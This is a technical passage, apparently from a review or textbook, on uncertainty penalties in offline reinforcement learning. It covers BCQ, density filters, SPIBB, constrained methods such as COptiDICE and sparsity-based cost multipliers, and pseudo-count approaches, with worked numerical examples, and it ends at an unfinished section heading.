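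The second set of experiments used four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Each log had 500,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from near-optimal to random across logs. These experiments compared only three methods, because Buckman and colleagues knew of no sound way to compute u(s) for a neural network. The unpenalised method did well on random data and badly on near-optimal data, and imitation did the opposite. The proximal method matched imitation on near-optimal logs and improved on it somewhat when the logs were more varied. In the game Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while the unpenalised method came close to optimal on logs of intermediate randomness, which shows that a penalty can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

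These results are averages of three trials, and training was unstable. Performance swung widely from one update of the target values to the next, and runs that started well often performed badly later. Buckman and colleagues needed about 250,000 gradient steps per update to avoid divergence, when fewer than 10,000 were typical. They predicted that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would make proximal methods obsolete. The gridworld results support that prediction only where counts are available, and the MinAtar experiments don't test it.

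### A threshold on joint density

The proximal penalty looks only at how often the log takes an action *given* the state. So does batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for extrapolation error. In the version for a fixed list of actions, the Bellman update may use an action only if

β̂(a|s) / (largest β̂ in that state) ≥ τ

where β̂(a|s) is the estimated probability that the behaviour policy takes a in s. With τ at 0.3, an action that the family takes on 20 per cent of evenings passes if its most common action has 60 per cent. At τ = 1 the method copies the most common action, and at τ = 0 it has no constraint. But suppose the log reaches some state only three times, with one action taken twice and another once. Their ratio is 0.5, so both actions pass, although their estimates rest on two records and one.

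Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, put the threshold on the joint density of state and action instead. Their filter is

ζ(s, a) = 1 if μ̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

where μ̂ is the estimated share of the log that the pair makes up. The Bellman target becomes

target = r + γ · max over a′ of ζ(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′)

The filter gives any pair below the threshold a value of zero. In the earlier heating example, it sets the value of full power at eight o'clock, which was never tried, to 0 instead of 15, and the seven o'clock target comes to the correct 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rule assumes that values can't be negative. If energy costs could outweigh comfort, zero might be too high an estimate, and one would first have to shift all the rewards upwards.

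The filter comes with a guarantee relative to the best policy that the log covers. Take any policy that spends at most a share ε of its time, with later steps discounted, on pairs below the threshold. With high probability, the learned policy's value falls short of that policy's by at most

K · (U/b) · V_max · √( ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ) / (1−γ)³ + ε · V_max / (1−γ) + approximation errors

K is a constant, n is the size of the log, V_max is the largest possible value, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies available to the method. U is the largest share of visits that any policy could give to a single pair at a single step, and is at most 1 when the states are discrete. With γ = 0.9, a policy that spends 1 per cent of its time below the threshold adds a tenth of V_max to the limit.

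U/b replaces the concentrability coefficient. The user sets it through b and doesn't have to assume anything about policies that the log covers poorly. Raising b tightens the limit but leaves fewer policies to compare with. The proof also assumes a form of Bellman completeness and an accurate density estimate, whose error is multiplied by U/b in the limit. This version of the guarantee applies to a method that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy. The guarantee for the simpler method, which uses the target above, has an extra error term that can persist when the best covered policy isn't optimal.

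### The rare transition and the combination lock

Liu and colleagues designed two small problems to show where the earlier methods fail. They ran each method 100 times at each log size and counted how often it found the optimal policy. They set b to 10 divided by the log size, so a pair needed ten records.

The combination lock takes ten steps, and the best policy has to reach a particular final state. This is hard because a series of common actions can lead to a very rare state. If the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time, a state that requires ten particular choices appears in one episode in 1,024, or about three times in a log of 3,000 episodes. BCQ accepts both actions at every step, because each has a conditional probability of one half, and it passes values from the rarest states back along the chain. BCQ did badly, while both versions of the density filter found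 the optimal policy when the log covered that policy.

The other problem lasts two steps and includes a rare transition. Small logs usually don't contain it, so they do no harm. As the logs grew, the transition appeared a few times, the other methods relied on values computed from those few records, and their success rates fell. With very large logs, the estimates became accurate and the success rates recovered. A state with a few records was more dangerous here than one with none, because a lucky result can only affect a method's estimates if the log contains it.

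In both problems, poor outcomes are hidden in states that have few records. The filter would discard a rare state just as readily if it were truly the best one. The experiments therefore show that a threshold on action probabilities can fail badly, but not how often real logs have this structure.

Liu and colleagues then tried CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with the states sorted into 10,000 bins and a log of 10,000 steps. The behaviour policy was near-optimal except that some of its actions were random, from 10 to 90 per cent depending on the log. The filter roughly matched or beat both imitation and the unpenalised method at every level of randomness. They tried thresholds equivalent to 5, 10 and 50 records and report the best for each log, which a practitioner couldn't identify without trials. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that high thresholds suit narrow logs and low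 ones suit varied logs, because varied logs spread their records over more pairs. They recommend the highest threshold that still keeps a significant fraction of the state-action space. Without running trials, a user can also check what fraction of the learned policy's choices at logged states pass the filter, and lower the threshold if that fraction is very small.

The version for continuous states adds the filter to BCQ. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, scores how typical each state is, and the filter ignores future value from states below the 2nd percentile. On a noisy Hopper log of 100,000 steps, BCQ rose above imitation and then collapsed, but the filtered version did not. In the final version of the paper, the filtered method scored 75.2 on D4RL's medium dataset for Hopper, against 54.5 for BCQ, and 68.1 on the one for Walker2d, against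 53.1. On HalfCheetah it was slightly behind, at 38.4 against 40.7. The filtered method also dropped BCQ's separate action-choosing network, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

### Equal densities with different errors

Unlike the small simulations, a percentile threshold has the drawback that it discards 2 per cent of the states whether that means 2,000 records or two million. Suppose a heater setting makes up 1 per cent of two logs, one with 1,000 records and the other with 1,000,000. The density is the same, but the first log has 10 records of the setting and the second has 10,000. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in their estimated average is 0.32 in the first log and 0.01 in the second. A threshold of b = 0.5 per cent would still accept the setting in both logs, and a threshold of 2 per cent would reject it in both.

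Setting b to 10/n, as in the 100-run experiments, turns the density threshold into a count threshold of ten. The ratio U/b then grows in proportion to n, so the first term of the guarantee's limit grows as √n instead of shrinking. If b stays fixed, that term does shrink, but an action below the threshold stays excluded however many records it collects. To admit rare actions eventually and still tighten the limit, b has to fall more slowly than 1/√n, so the required count must grow faster than √n. At a million records, that means requiring more than about 1,000, up to a constant, instead of ten.

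Counts can mislead too. Say the log holds 100 records of one action, whose results have a standard deviation of 5, and 4 records of another, whose results have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √n, is

5 / √100 = 0.5 for the first action

0.1 / √4 = 0.05 for the second

The noisy action has 100 records and the steady one has 4, but the noisy action's error is ten times as large. A penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of records, would rank them in the opposite order, with 0.1 for the noisy action and 0.5 for the steady one. The noisy action would need 10,000 records to match the steady action's error.

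This calculation takes the standard deviations as known. A learner with four records has to estimate the spread from those records, which may look steady by luck. If the second action makes the boiler cut out once in a hundred uses, four records will include no cut-out 96 per cent of the time. Buckman and colleagues suggest empirical Bernstein intervals, which use the observed variance and so shrink faster for steady outcomes. The standard interval also adds a term for rare outcomes that the sample may have missed. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, that term is about 2.9 with four records, which is wider than the entire range. A few steady records justify a low error estimate only if there are other grounds to believe that the outcome hardly varies, such as knowledge of how the heater works.

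### Returning to the behaviour policy

Where a value estimate is unreliable, a method can follow the behaviour policy instead of lowering the estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced one such method, SPIBB. In each state, SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's probability for every action with fewer than N records and gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among the rest.

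Suppose a family uses 1 kilowatt on 70 per cent of evenings, 2 on 25 per cent and 3 on 5 per cent, and the log has 140, 50 and 10 records of these levels. The value estimates are 8, 9 and 12, and N is 20. SPIBB keeps 3 kilowatts at 5 per cent despite its high estimate, because it has fewer than N records, and raises 2 kilowatts to 95 per cent. A looser variant can also lower the share of an action that has few records and looks bad. It has no safety proof, but it usually did better in experiments.

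SPIBB's guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy. The count needed for a given ζ, in the form that *More for Less* (2023) derives, is

N = 32 · V_max² · ln( 2SA · 2^S / δ ) / ( ζ² (1−γ)² )

For a grid of 25 squares and four actions, with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the proof requires a threshold of about 33 million records per pair. Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. The proof explains the method's design, but the evidence that such small thresholds are safe comes from the experiments.

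The main experiment used that 25-square grid, where the agent moved in its chosen direction 75 per cent of the time. The behaviour policy was worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues made a log and trained a policy on it 100,000 times, then measured the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs. The unpenalised method improved on the behaviour policy on average, but it learned disastrous policies fairly often, sometimes even from very large logs. The behaviour policy took some actions so seldom that even a large log held only one or two records of them. SPIBB was safe in nearly all settings, and the exceptions came from its stricter version with a low N and logs of ten journeys.

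RaMDP, a rival method that subtracts a count-based penalty from the reward, was sensitive to the strength of that penalty. At 0.003, its average performance was among the best, but its worst runs on small logs were poor. At 0.002 or below, it behaved like the unpenalised method. At 0.004 or above, it ignored the goal and learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the log was densest, because avoiding the penalty for thin data outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

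SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the behaviour policy is. Laroche and colleagues varied its quality on randomly generated problems with 50 states. When it was poor, the unpenalised method and RaMDP did better than SPIBB, which was too cautious on small logs. When it was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods remained safe. They also tested SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with continuous states, replacing counts with *pseudo-counts*. Each record of the same action adds 1 minus the distance between its state and the current state, or nothing if that distance is more than 1. With pseudo-count thresholds of 8 or more, SPIBB improved on the behaviour policy even in the worst 10 per cent of runs. They chose this task partly because the distance measure suited it.

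### When the behaviour policy is unknown

SPIBB requires the behaviour policy, which Liu and colleagues object is unknown in many settings. A hospital's records, for example, contain the doctors' treatments but not the probabilities with which they chose them. The learner then has to estimate those probabilities, and the estimate is worst where SPIBB relies on it. If the log contains only two visits to a state and the family used full power both times, the estimated probability of full power is 100 per cent, even if the true figure is 5 per cent.

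The value estimates also become less accurate. SPIBB's Bellman target averages over the rarely recorded actions using the behaviour policy's probabilities. If full power has an inflated estimate of 15, that estimate enters the target with a weight of 1 instead of 0.05. The density filter would count it as zero. On the rare-transition problem, SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy was among the methods whose success rate fell as the log grew.

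*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) answers part of this objection. It proves safety bounds for SPIBB with an estimated behaviour policy in problems with finitely many states, and supports them with tests on random problems. SPIBB also had to estimate the behaviour policy in Liu and colleagues' CartPole experiments, and the earlier version of their paper reports that SPIBB tied with the density filter in most settings. So the failure is real, but it seems to occur only in problems where rare states strongly affect the decision. Researchers still build on SPIBB, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known behaviour policy but notes that one can estimate it from the log.

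Another limitation is that SPIBB measures uncertainty only by the number of visits, as *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out. With N at 20, it would treat the 100 noisy records from the example above as reliable and the 4 steady ones as unreliable.

### The same uncertainty as a penalty or as a limit

Comparisons between SPIBB and penalties usually change two things at once, the measure of uncertainty and what the method does with it. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave both approaches the same uncertainty estimates. Their method, deep-SPIBB, extends a version of SPIBB that replaces the all-or-nothing count threshold with a budget for departures from the behaviour policy:

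Σ over a of u(s, a) · |π(a|s) − β̂(a|s)| ≤ ε

If u is 1/√n, where n is the number of records of an action, then 400 records of action A and 4 of action B give u = 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. Each unit of probability moved from A to B uses the sum, 0.55, of the budget. With a budget of ε = 0.11, the policy can move 0.2, which raises B's share from about 1 per cent to 21 per cent. The rival method subtracted a multiple of the same u from the Bellman target.

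The experiments used two simple tasks, Cartpole and Catch, in which the agent catches a falling object shown in a small image. Each task had five kinds of log, with ten random seeds per kind. Standard deep-SPIBB beat the penalised method on nine of the ten combinations of task and log type. A generalised version, with separate uncertainty budgets for training and for the final policy, beat it on all ten. The gap was especially large on Catch, where the image input and small logs made uncertainty harder to estimate. On Atari games with 1 per cent of the usual data, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as much as imitation, while the penalised method never matched imitation.

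Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods behave when the user sets caution to its maximum. Deep-SPIBB becomes the behaviour policy, while the penalised method ignores the reward and moves to where its uncertainty estimate is lowest, even if that estimate is low by mistake. No penalty strength fixes such a mistake, because a weak penalty leaves the method exposed to inflated values. RaMDP has the same problem when it moves to the middle of the grid, even though its counts are accurate.

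The comparison is limited because the generalised version had an extra setting to adjust, and choosing such settings without trials in the environment remains an unsolved problem. The method also handles only a fixed list of actions. CQL, a popular method, lowers the values of unrecorded actions without estimating uncertainty. Deep-SPIBB clearly outperformed both BCQ and CQL on Cartpole but only roughly matched CQL on Atari.

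To estimate uncertainty, they trained an ensemble to predict the outputs of random functions, took its uncertainty about the state, and divided that by the square root of the action's estimated probability. With exact counts, this formula reduces to the usual 1/√n. On the Atari game Seaquest, it did much better than an ensemble that took the state and action together. The action probability alone also beat that joint ensemble, and adding the state's uncertainty helped little. Liu and colleagues' combination lock shows why a method should account for how rare a state is, but in Seaquest either that rarity didn't matter or the ensemble estimated it too poorly to help.

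## A test of sparsity as a warning of hidden danger

The methods so far penalise thin data because it can make a reward look too high. When a policy must also keep some kind of harm below a limit, thin data can make the harm look too small. In constrained offline reinforcement learning, each record contains a *cost* as well as a reward, and the task is to

maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ ĉ

where V_R and V_C are the policy's expected reward and cost per step, with later steps discounted, and ĉ is the limit. A heating log might record a cost of 1 for every hour in which an elderly resident's bedroom is below 16 degrees, and 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.1 then allows one cold hour in ten.

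A common approach is to train the policy on reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that incomplete coverage biases the cost estimate and so distorts λ, which can make the policy unsafe or too cautious.

Errors in cost estimates also affect decisions differently from errors in reward estimates. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the best action still ranks first. But if a policy's true cost is 0.12 and its estimated cost is 0.08, the policy appears to meet a limit of 0.1 and then exceeds it in use.

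If an action incurs a cost 30 per cent of the time and the log has three records of it, there is a 34 per cent chance that all three show zero cost. The selection effect that favours inflated rewards then also favours policies that look safe by luck. Some logs also leave out danger by design. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who stop a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot would have crashed a moment later.

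### COptiDICE's upper bound on cost

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) estimates a weight w(s, a) for each state-action pair, equal to the new policy's share of visits to the pair divided by the log's share. The largest such ratio is the concentrability coefficient. The method estimates the new policy's cost as the average of w × cost over the log, and separately penalizes weights that differ greatly from 1.

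Policies that met the limit according to this plain estimate often exceeded it in the simulator. The full method therefore uses an upper bound on the cost, which it finds by reweighting the logged records to make the estimated cost as high as possible under two restrictions. The reweighted log must stay within a distance ε of the original, measured by KL divergence, and the visits to each state must still be consistent with the transitions that lead there. The method then adjusts λ according to this upper bound.

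For example, a log might contain 1,000 one-step trajectories. Action A has 990 records, 99 of them with a cost of 1, and action B has 10 records, one with a cost of 1, so both actions have an average cost of 0.1. In their experiments on small problems, Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1 divided by the number of trajectories, which is 0.0001 here. The upper bound is then about 0.104 for a policy that copies the log and about 0.145 for one that always chooses B. The bound is looser for a policy that depends on few records, even though the method never counts them.

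Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, a version of SPIBB adapted to costs and COptiDICE without the upper bound both kept costs down fairly well, but full COptiDICE was stricter. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, only full COptiDICE generally met the limit, though it gave up some reward on the smallest logs to do so.

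### Multiplying the cost where data are sparse

Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the upper bound with a simpler calculation. They argue that the extra optimisation can be unstable, and that cost estimates are most likely to be wrong in the sparse regions between recorded points. So they raise the recorded costs there before training. In problems with few states and actions, the rule is

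adjusted cost = recorded cost × (1 + α/√n)

where n is the pair's count and α sets the strength. The 1/√n is the familiar count penalty, applied here to costs. With α = 2, four records double the cost and 400 records raise it by a tenth. In the example above, always choosing B gets an adjusted cost of 0.163, and copying the log gets 0.107. COptiDICE's bound ranks the two policies in the same order.

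Counts don't work for continuous states, so Cho and Sun use clusters instead:

1. K-means clustering divides the logged states into K groups, placing each state with the nearest group average, or centroid.
2. For each cluster, they compute the average squared distance between its states and its centroid, divided by the number of state dimensions.
3. They standardise these spreads so that clusters have comparable scores.
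4. In each training batch, they apply a softmax to the scores, which exponentiates them and divides by their total, and multiply the results by the batch size. The multiplier must be at least 1.

If a batch has four records with scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1, the softmax gives multipliers of 0.29, 0.79, 0.79 and 2.14. Raising the first three to the minimum of 1 leaves 1, 1, 1 and 2.14, so only the last record's cost changes.

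Like a density threshold, this measure doesn't reflect the total amount of data. The table version's multiplier approaches 1 as records accumulate, but this one can stay at 2.14 no matter how large the log grows.

### The random problems and CartPole

Cho and Sun first looked at where COptiDICE's cost estimates go wrong without the upper bound, using a random problem with 50 states and 4 actions. The ten largest errors fell on state-action pairs with relatively high multipliers, in both a small log and a moderate one. This supports the idea that errors are larger where data are sparse. But the problem has 200 pairs, and Cho and Sun don't report how many of the others had high multipliers and accurate estimates, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

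Cho and Sun then compared methods on random problems of this size, following Lee and colleagues' design, with a cost limit of 0.1. They used one set of logs from policies that met the limit and another from policies that didn't. The sparsity method and full COptiDICE both met the limit consistently, even with few trajectories, and earned similar rewards, but the sparsity method needed less computation. We can't tell from this experiment which method is slightly better, because Cho and Sun give the results only as curves and used 10 random seeds, compared with Lee and colleagues' 10,000 runs.

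The continuous test was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole while staying within part of its track. The sparsity method stayed under the cost limit and earned more reward than both full COptiDICE and a uniform penalty, which multiplies every cost by the same constant. The paper mentions four environments chosen for continuous tests but reports results only for CartPole.

The uniform penalty is the more informative comparison. Doubling every cost under a limit of 0.1 is the same as halving the limit to 0.05, so the experiment tests whether extra caution in sparse regions loses less reward than a stricter limit everywhere. The result favours sparsity, but Cho and Sun chose the uniform constant by trial and error until the cost stayed below the limit, and a constant slightly larger than necessary would lose reward for no benefit. A better test would compare rewards at equal real cost.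 Shuffling the multipliers among the clusters would also help, since a shuffled version that did equally well would mean that sparsity wasn't responsible.

Theory also supports a stricter limit everywhere. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) prove that a method can avoid all violations with high probability by tightening the constraint by the same amount everywhere and capping the ratio of the policy's visits to the log's. The cap deals with thin data. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which some policy meets the constraint with room to spare.

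COptiDICE is also a weak safety baseline. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran it on DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. Its average cost was 1.78, 1.47 and 1.58 in the three groups of tasks, while their own method, CORSDICE, averaged 0.71, 0.77 and 0.85. CORSDICE adjusts λ using a plain cost estimate rather than an upper bound, so much of the improvement probably comes from estimating cost more accurately. COptiDICE also has to derive a policy from its estimated weights, and *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) proves that this step can be unreliable with finite data, even with two states and two actions.

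### Recorded costs of zero

A multiplier can't raise a recorded cost of zero. If a dangerous action has three records and none shows a cost, α = 2 gives a multiplier of 2.15, but the adjusted cost is still 0. The method therefore gives no warning when the records show no sign of the danger, which is when a warning would be most useful.

COptiDICE's upper bound has a similar gap. If all ten of B's records had shown zero cost, no reweighting could have raised the estimated cost of always choosing B. If B's true rate of incurring a cost were 10 per cent, ten records would all show zero about 35 per cent of the time.

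The random problems could not have revealed this, because in Lee and colleagues' design each state-action pair has a fixed cost, which a single record shows exactly. One action in every state really is free, and the other costs come from a continuous distribution that almost never produces an exact zero. The learner doesn't know where each action leads, however. A free action may lead to an expensive state, and the multiplier adds no caution for that uncertainty to the free action itself. The random problems did include this milder difficulty, and the sparsity method still met the limit.

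In CartPole, the cost is 1 when the cart leaves the permitted part of the track and 0 otherwise. A log without violations would therefore have exposed the problem, but Cho and Sun chose environments whose data included violations.

Xue and colleagues ran the harder test on other methods. They removed every unsafe record from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks and trained three leading safe offline methods, FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, on the rest. They then added their own system, PROCO, to each. PROCO uses a language model to write a cost function from a plain description of what is unsafe, and checks the function against 100 unsafe records that were set aside. It then uses a model of the environment, learned from the log, to generate examples of violations by simulating short continuations of the recorded states.

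| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The results are averages over three random seeds. Cho and Sun's multiplier wasn't in the comparison, but it would have had no effect with these logs because every recorded cost was zero. PROCO's improvement depends on information about danger from outside the log and came with a large loss of reward.

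Adding a penalty to the cost would raise the zeros. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) similarly subtracts a penalty from rewards, with a larger penalty where the nearest records are farther away. But adding a penalty to costs can rule out every policy. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the penalty is 1/√n for a decision with n records, and every decision has the same number of records. Even a policy that never causes harm would then need at least 100 records of each decision to meet the limit.

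### Spread is not a count, and states are not actions

Measuring sparsity by the spread within a cluster can rank regions in the wrong order. For example, if one cluster has two records, at positions 1.00 and 1.02, their average squared distance from the centroid is 0.0001. If another has 10,000 records spread evenly over a stretch of length 1, the average is 0.083. The method rates the second cluster as far sparser, although it has 5,000 times as many records. A cluster with a single record has zero spread, so it gets the lowest possible sparsity score.

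Spread is a reasonable stand-in for density when every cluster has many records, because k-means then tends to produce wide clusters where points are far apart. Cho and Sun show CartPole's states divided into 10, 50 and 100 clusters. With a large log and so few clusters, tiny clusters are probably rare, and good average performance would not reveal what happens in them. Two simple checks would be to compare each cluster's spread with its number of records and to add a few isolated records to the log.

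The continuous measure also ignores actions. If the log has 10,000 records of the cart near the end of the track, and the force always pushes it back towards the middle, the region looks well covered even though the log contains nothing about pushing outwards. Cho and Sun justify using states alone by citing earlier work on exploration that found little benefit in also counting actions. But an offline program, unlike an exploring one, can't try the missing action. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' offline tests on Seaquest, the probability of the action was the more useful part of the signal.

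CartPole was a poor test of this weakness because the sparsity method ran on top of COptiDICE, which already discourages unrecorded actions by imitating recorded ones in proportion to their weights. Cho and Sun present the multiplier as an addition to any constrained algorithm, but many algorithms estimate costs for unrecorded actions, and changing the recorded costs doesn't directly correct those estimates. The table version's success isn't evidence against this weakness, since its counts do include the action.

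### Raising the estimate instead of the record

Some more recent methods avoid the problem of zeros by changing the *estimated* cost. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a generative network on the logged states and actions, then use it to produce new pairs, some deliberately perturbed. A classifier picks out the pairs that are unsafe or out-of-distribution, and training raises their estimated costs and lowers their estimated rewards. The method takes actions into account and can assign a cost where the log shows none. But it sorts pairs into categories, so it doesn't scale caution smoothly with the amount of data. Tao and colleagues report competitive results on DSRL, with the clearest gains in safety.

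*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) accounts for uncertainty by training an ensemble of cost estimators and using their mean plus k standard deviations as a cautious bound on cost. If the estimates for an action are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.08, so k = 2 gives a bound of about 0.26. Where every recorded cost is zero, the bound can still be positive if the estimators disagree or their mean is above zero, but it is zero if they have all learned to predict zero.

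Another option is to leave the costs unchanged and limit how far the new policy can move from the behaviour policy. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies the budgeted version of SPIBB to several objectives, including cost, and guarantees with high probability that the new policy is not much worse than the behaviour policy on any of them. A recorded cost of zero doesn't weaken the restriction, because moving probability to or from a state-action pair with few records uses more of the budget whatever the pair's cost. The guarantee is much less useful when the behaviour policy is itself unsafe, as in Lee and colleagues' random problems, where the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11.

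## Benchmark results for methods that estimate density

When states are continuous, as a robot's joint angles are, almost every exact state-action pair has a count of zero or one. A penalty of 1/√n, where n is that count, is then the same for an action that barely differs from a recorded one and an action that makes the robot fall over.

Sorting state-action pairs into bins helps only in small problems. In Hopper, the state has 11 numbers and the action has 3. Dividing the range of each number into five parts gives 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion bins, so a dataset of a million steps leaves at least 99.98 per cent of them empty.

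Researchers have tested several substitutes for the count, mostly on D4RL. Some substitutes estimate how many records resemble a state-action pair. Others estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to take an action in a state, how often a policy would visit each pair in the long run, or how familiar the next state will be.

### Pseudo-counts from a grid

*Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Huang, 2024) groups records into coarse boxes. Its method, GPC, divides the recorded range of each variable into equal intervals, converts each record's interval numbers into a single integer, and counts the records that share that integer. Training uses only states from the log, so GPC can look those up directly, and the grid matters mainly for actions. With 15 intervals for each of Hopper's three action variables, there are 3,375 action boxes.

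GPC leaves the Bellman target alone for recorded pairs. For an action that the current policy proposes, it uses

u(s, a) = α · √( ln T / n′(s, a) )

target = max{ Q(s, a) − u(s, a), 0 }

where n′ is the pseudo-count, T is the number of training rounds so far, and α sets the strength. With α = 4 and T = 1,000, the penalty is 5.3 for a pseudo-count of 4 and 0.53 for a pseudo-count of 400. The penalty is a tenth as large when the proposed action comes one step later, in the state that follows a recorded decision.

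Shen and Huang prove that, in a linear model, a constant multiple of this penalty bounds the error if the boxes are small enough. But small boxes hold few records, and the proof doesn't give the constant. Unrelated pairs can also share the same integers, which makes an unfamiliar action look well recorded. Shen and Huang argue that the policy will rarely select such actions.

A more basic difficulty is that Shen and Huang describe n′ as the number of times a pair has been selected. They expect the penalty to shrink during training so that the policy can move beyond the log. This makes sense in online learning, where each selection brings a new result, but selecting an action again during offline training adds no evidence about it.

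On the 15 D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Shen and Huang report an average score of 78.5 for GPC over five seeds. PBRL, which uses an ensemble of ten networks, averaged 74.4, and IQL, which never evaluates actions outside the dataset, averaged 68.8. GPC was also faster than the ensemble, taking 48 seconds per training round compared with 179.

GPC's advantage over PBRL depends on the number of action dimensions. In the three Maze2D tasks, where actions have two dimensions, GPC averaged 126.3 and PBRL 74.1. In three Adroit tasks with expert data, where actions have 24 to 28 dimensions, GPC averaged 105.1 and PBRL 120.3. Splitting each Adroit action dimension into even two intervals would create at least 16.8 million boxes, so Shen and Huang used one interval. All actions within the recorded range then fall in the same box and get the same pseudo-count in a given state.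 The Adroit scores therefore provide little evidence about counting actions.

### Pseudo-counts from learned codes

A grid also splits neighbours. With boxes two degrees wide, indoor temperatures of 19.9 and 20.1 degrees can fall in different boxes while 20.1 and 21.9 share one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network choose the boxes instead:

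1. An encoder compresses the state and action into 64 numbers, which the method splits into four groups of 16.
2. Each group has a codebook of 256 learned vectors, and the method finds the nearest vector to the group's numbers.
3. The labels of the four nearest vectors form a code, such as 17–203–5–88. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, whatever the dimension of the original problem.
4. A counting Bloom filter, a compact table of shared counters, records how often each code occurs.

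Each code increments several counters, and the filter takes the smallest as the code's count. Collisions between codes can only make this count too high, so any error makes a pair look more common in the data than it is.

Ordinary training updates only the nearest vector, and about 40 per cent of the vectors went unused. Chen and colleagues therefore add fuzzy clustering, which moves every vector in a codebook towards each data point with weight

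f_k = d_k⁻² / Σ over j of d_j⁻²

where d_k is the distance from the point to vector k. If three vectors lie at distances 1, 2 and 2, their weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With this change, the method used nearly all the vectors.

The penalty is c · ln(t)/√n′, where t is the training step and c is a constant that varies by task. Chen and colleagues want the penalty to be large early in training and small later, but ln(t) grows with t. It doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, so a pair's pseudo-count n′ has to quadruple over that period to keep its penalty constant.

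The new method averaged 83.3 on the 15 locomotion datasets and beat GPC on 13 of them. On the six Maze2D and Adroit tasks, it averaged 142.7, compared with 115.7 for GPC. Nearly all of that gain came from the two larger mazes. On the Adroit hammer task, the new method scored 85.7, about ten points lower than GPC.

Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence that the quality of the count matters. On HalfCheetah's expert data, training failed to converge with one or two codebooks, or with four or eight codebooks but no fuzzy clustering, presumably because coarse codes gave good and bad actions the same count. They compared the filter's counts with the true ones only in grid worlds of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares with four actions, where the two matched. This shows that the filter can count up to 1,024 distinct state-action pairs, but it is little evidence that the learned codes group a robot's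 actions sensibly, which is harder.

### BEAR and the case for matching support

Another approach estimates β(a|s), the probability density of the behaviour policy's actions in a given state. These methods build on the argument in BEAR (Kumar et al., 2019) that the new policy should stay within the behaviour policy's support rather than match the proportions of actions in the log.

The family uses 2 kilowatts on 90 per cent of evenings and 3 kilowatts on the rest. A policy that only has to stay within the support of the data can use 3 kilowatts every evening, because the data include both settings. This looser rule still excludes the untried actions that cause extrapolation error.

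Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as a restricted Bellman target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ with β(a′|s′) > ε of Q(s′, a′)

The bound on the loss in value from excluding rare actions follows BEAR's analysis. If excluding them lowers each target by at most x, the resulting values are at most x/(1−γ) below the optimal ones. With γ = 0.9 and x = 0.2, that is 2. Raising the threshold ε increases x, while lowering it admits actions with less data. The bound covers only the loss from excluding actions and assumes that the remaining values are estimated correctly.

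BEAR applies this threshold indirectly, by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a sample of the new policy's actions with a sample of the behaviour policy's. With large samples, this measure also detects differences in how often the two policies choose each action. Wu and colleagues object that BEAR relies on an empirical finding that the measure roughly tracks support when there are only a few samples.

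### SPOT and CPED

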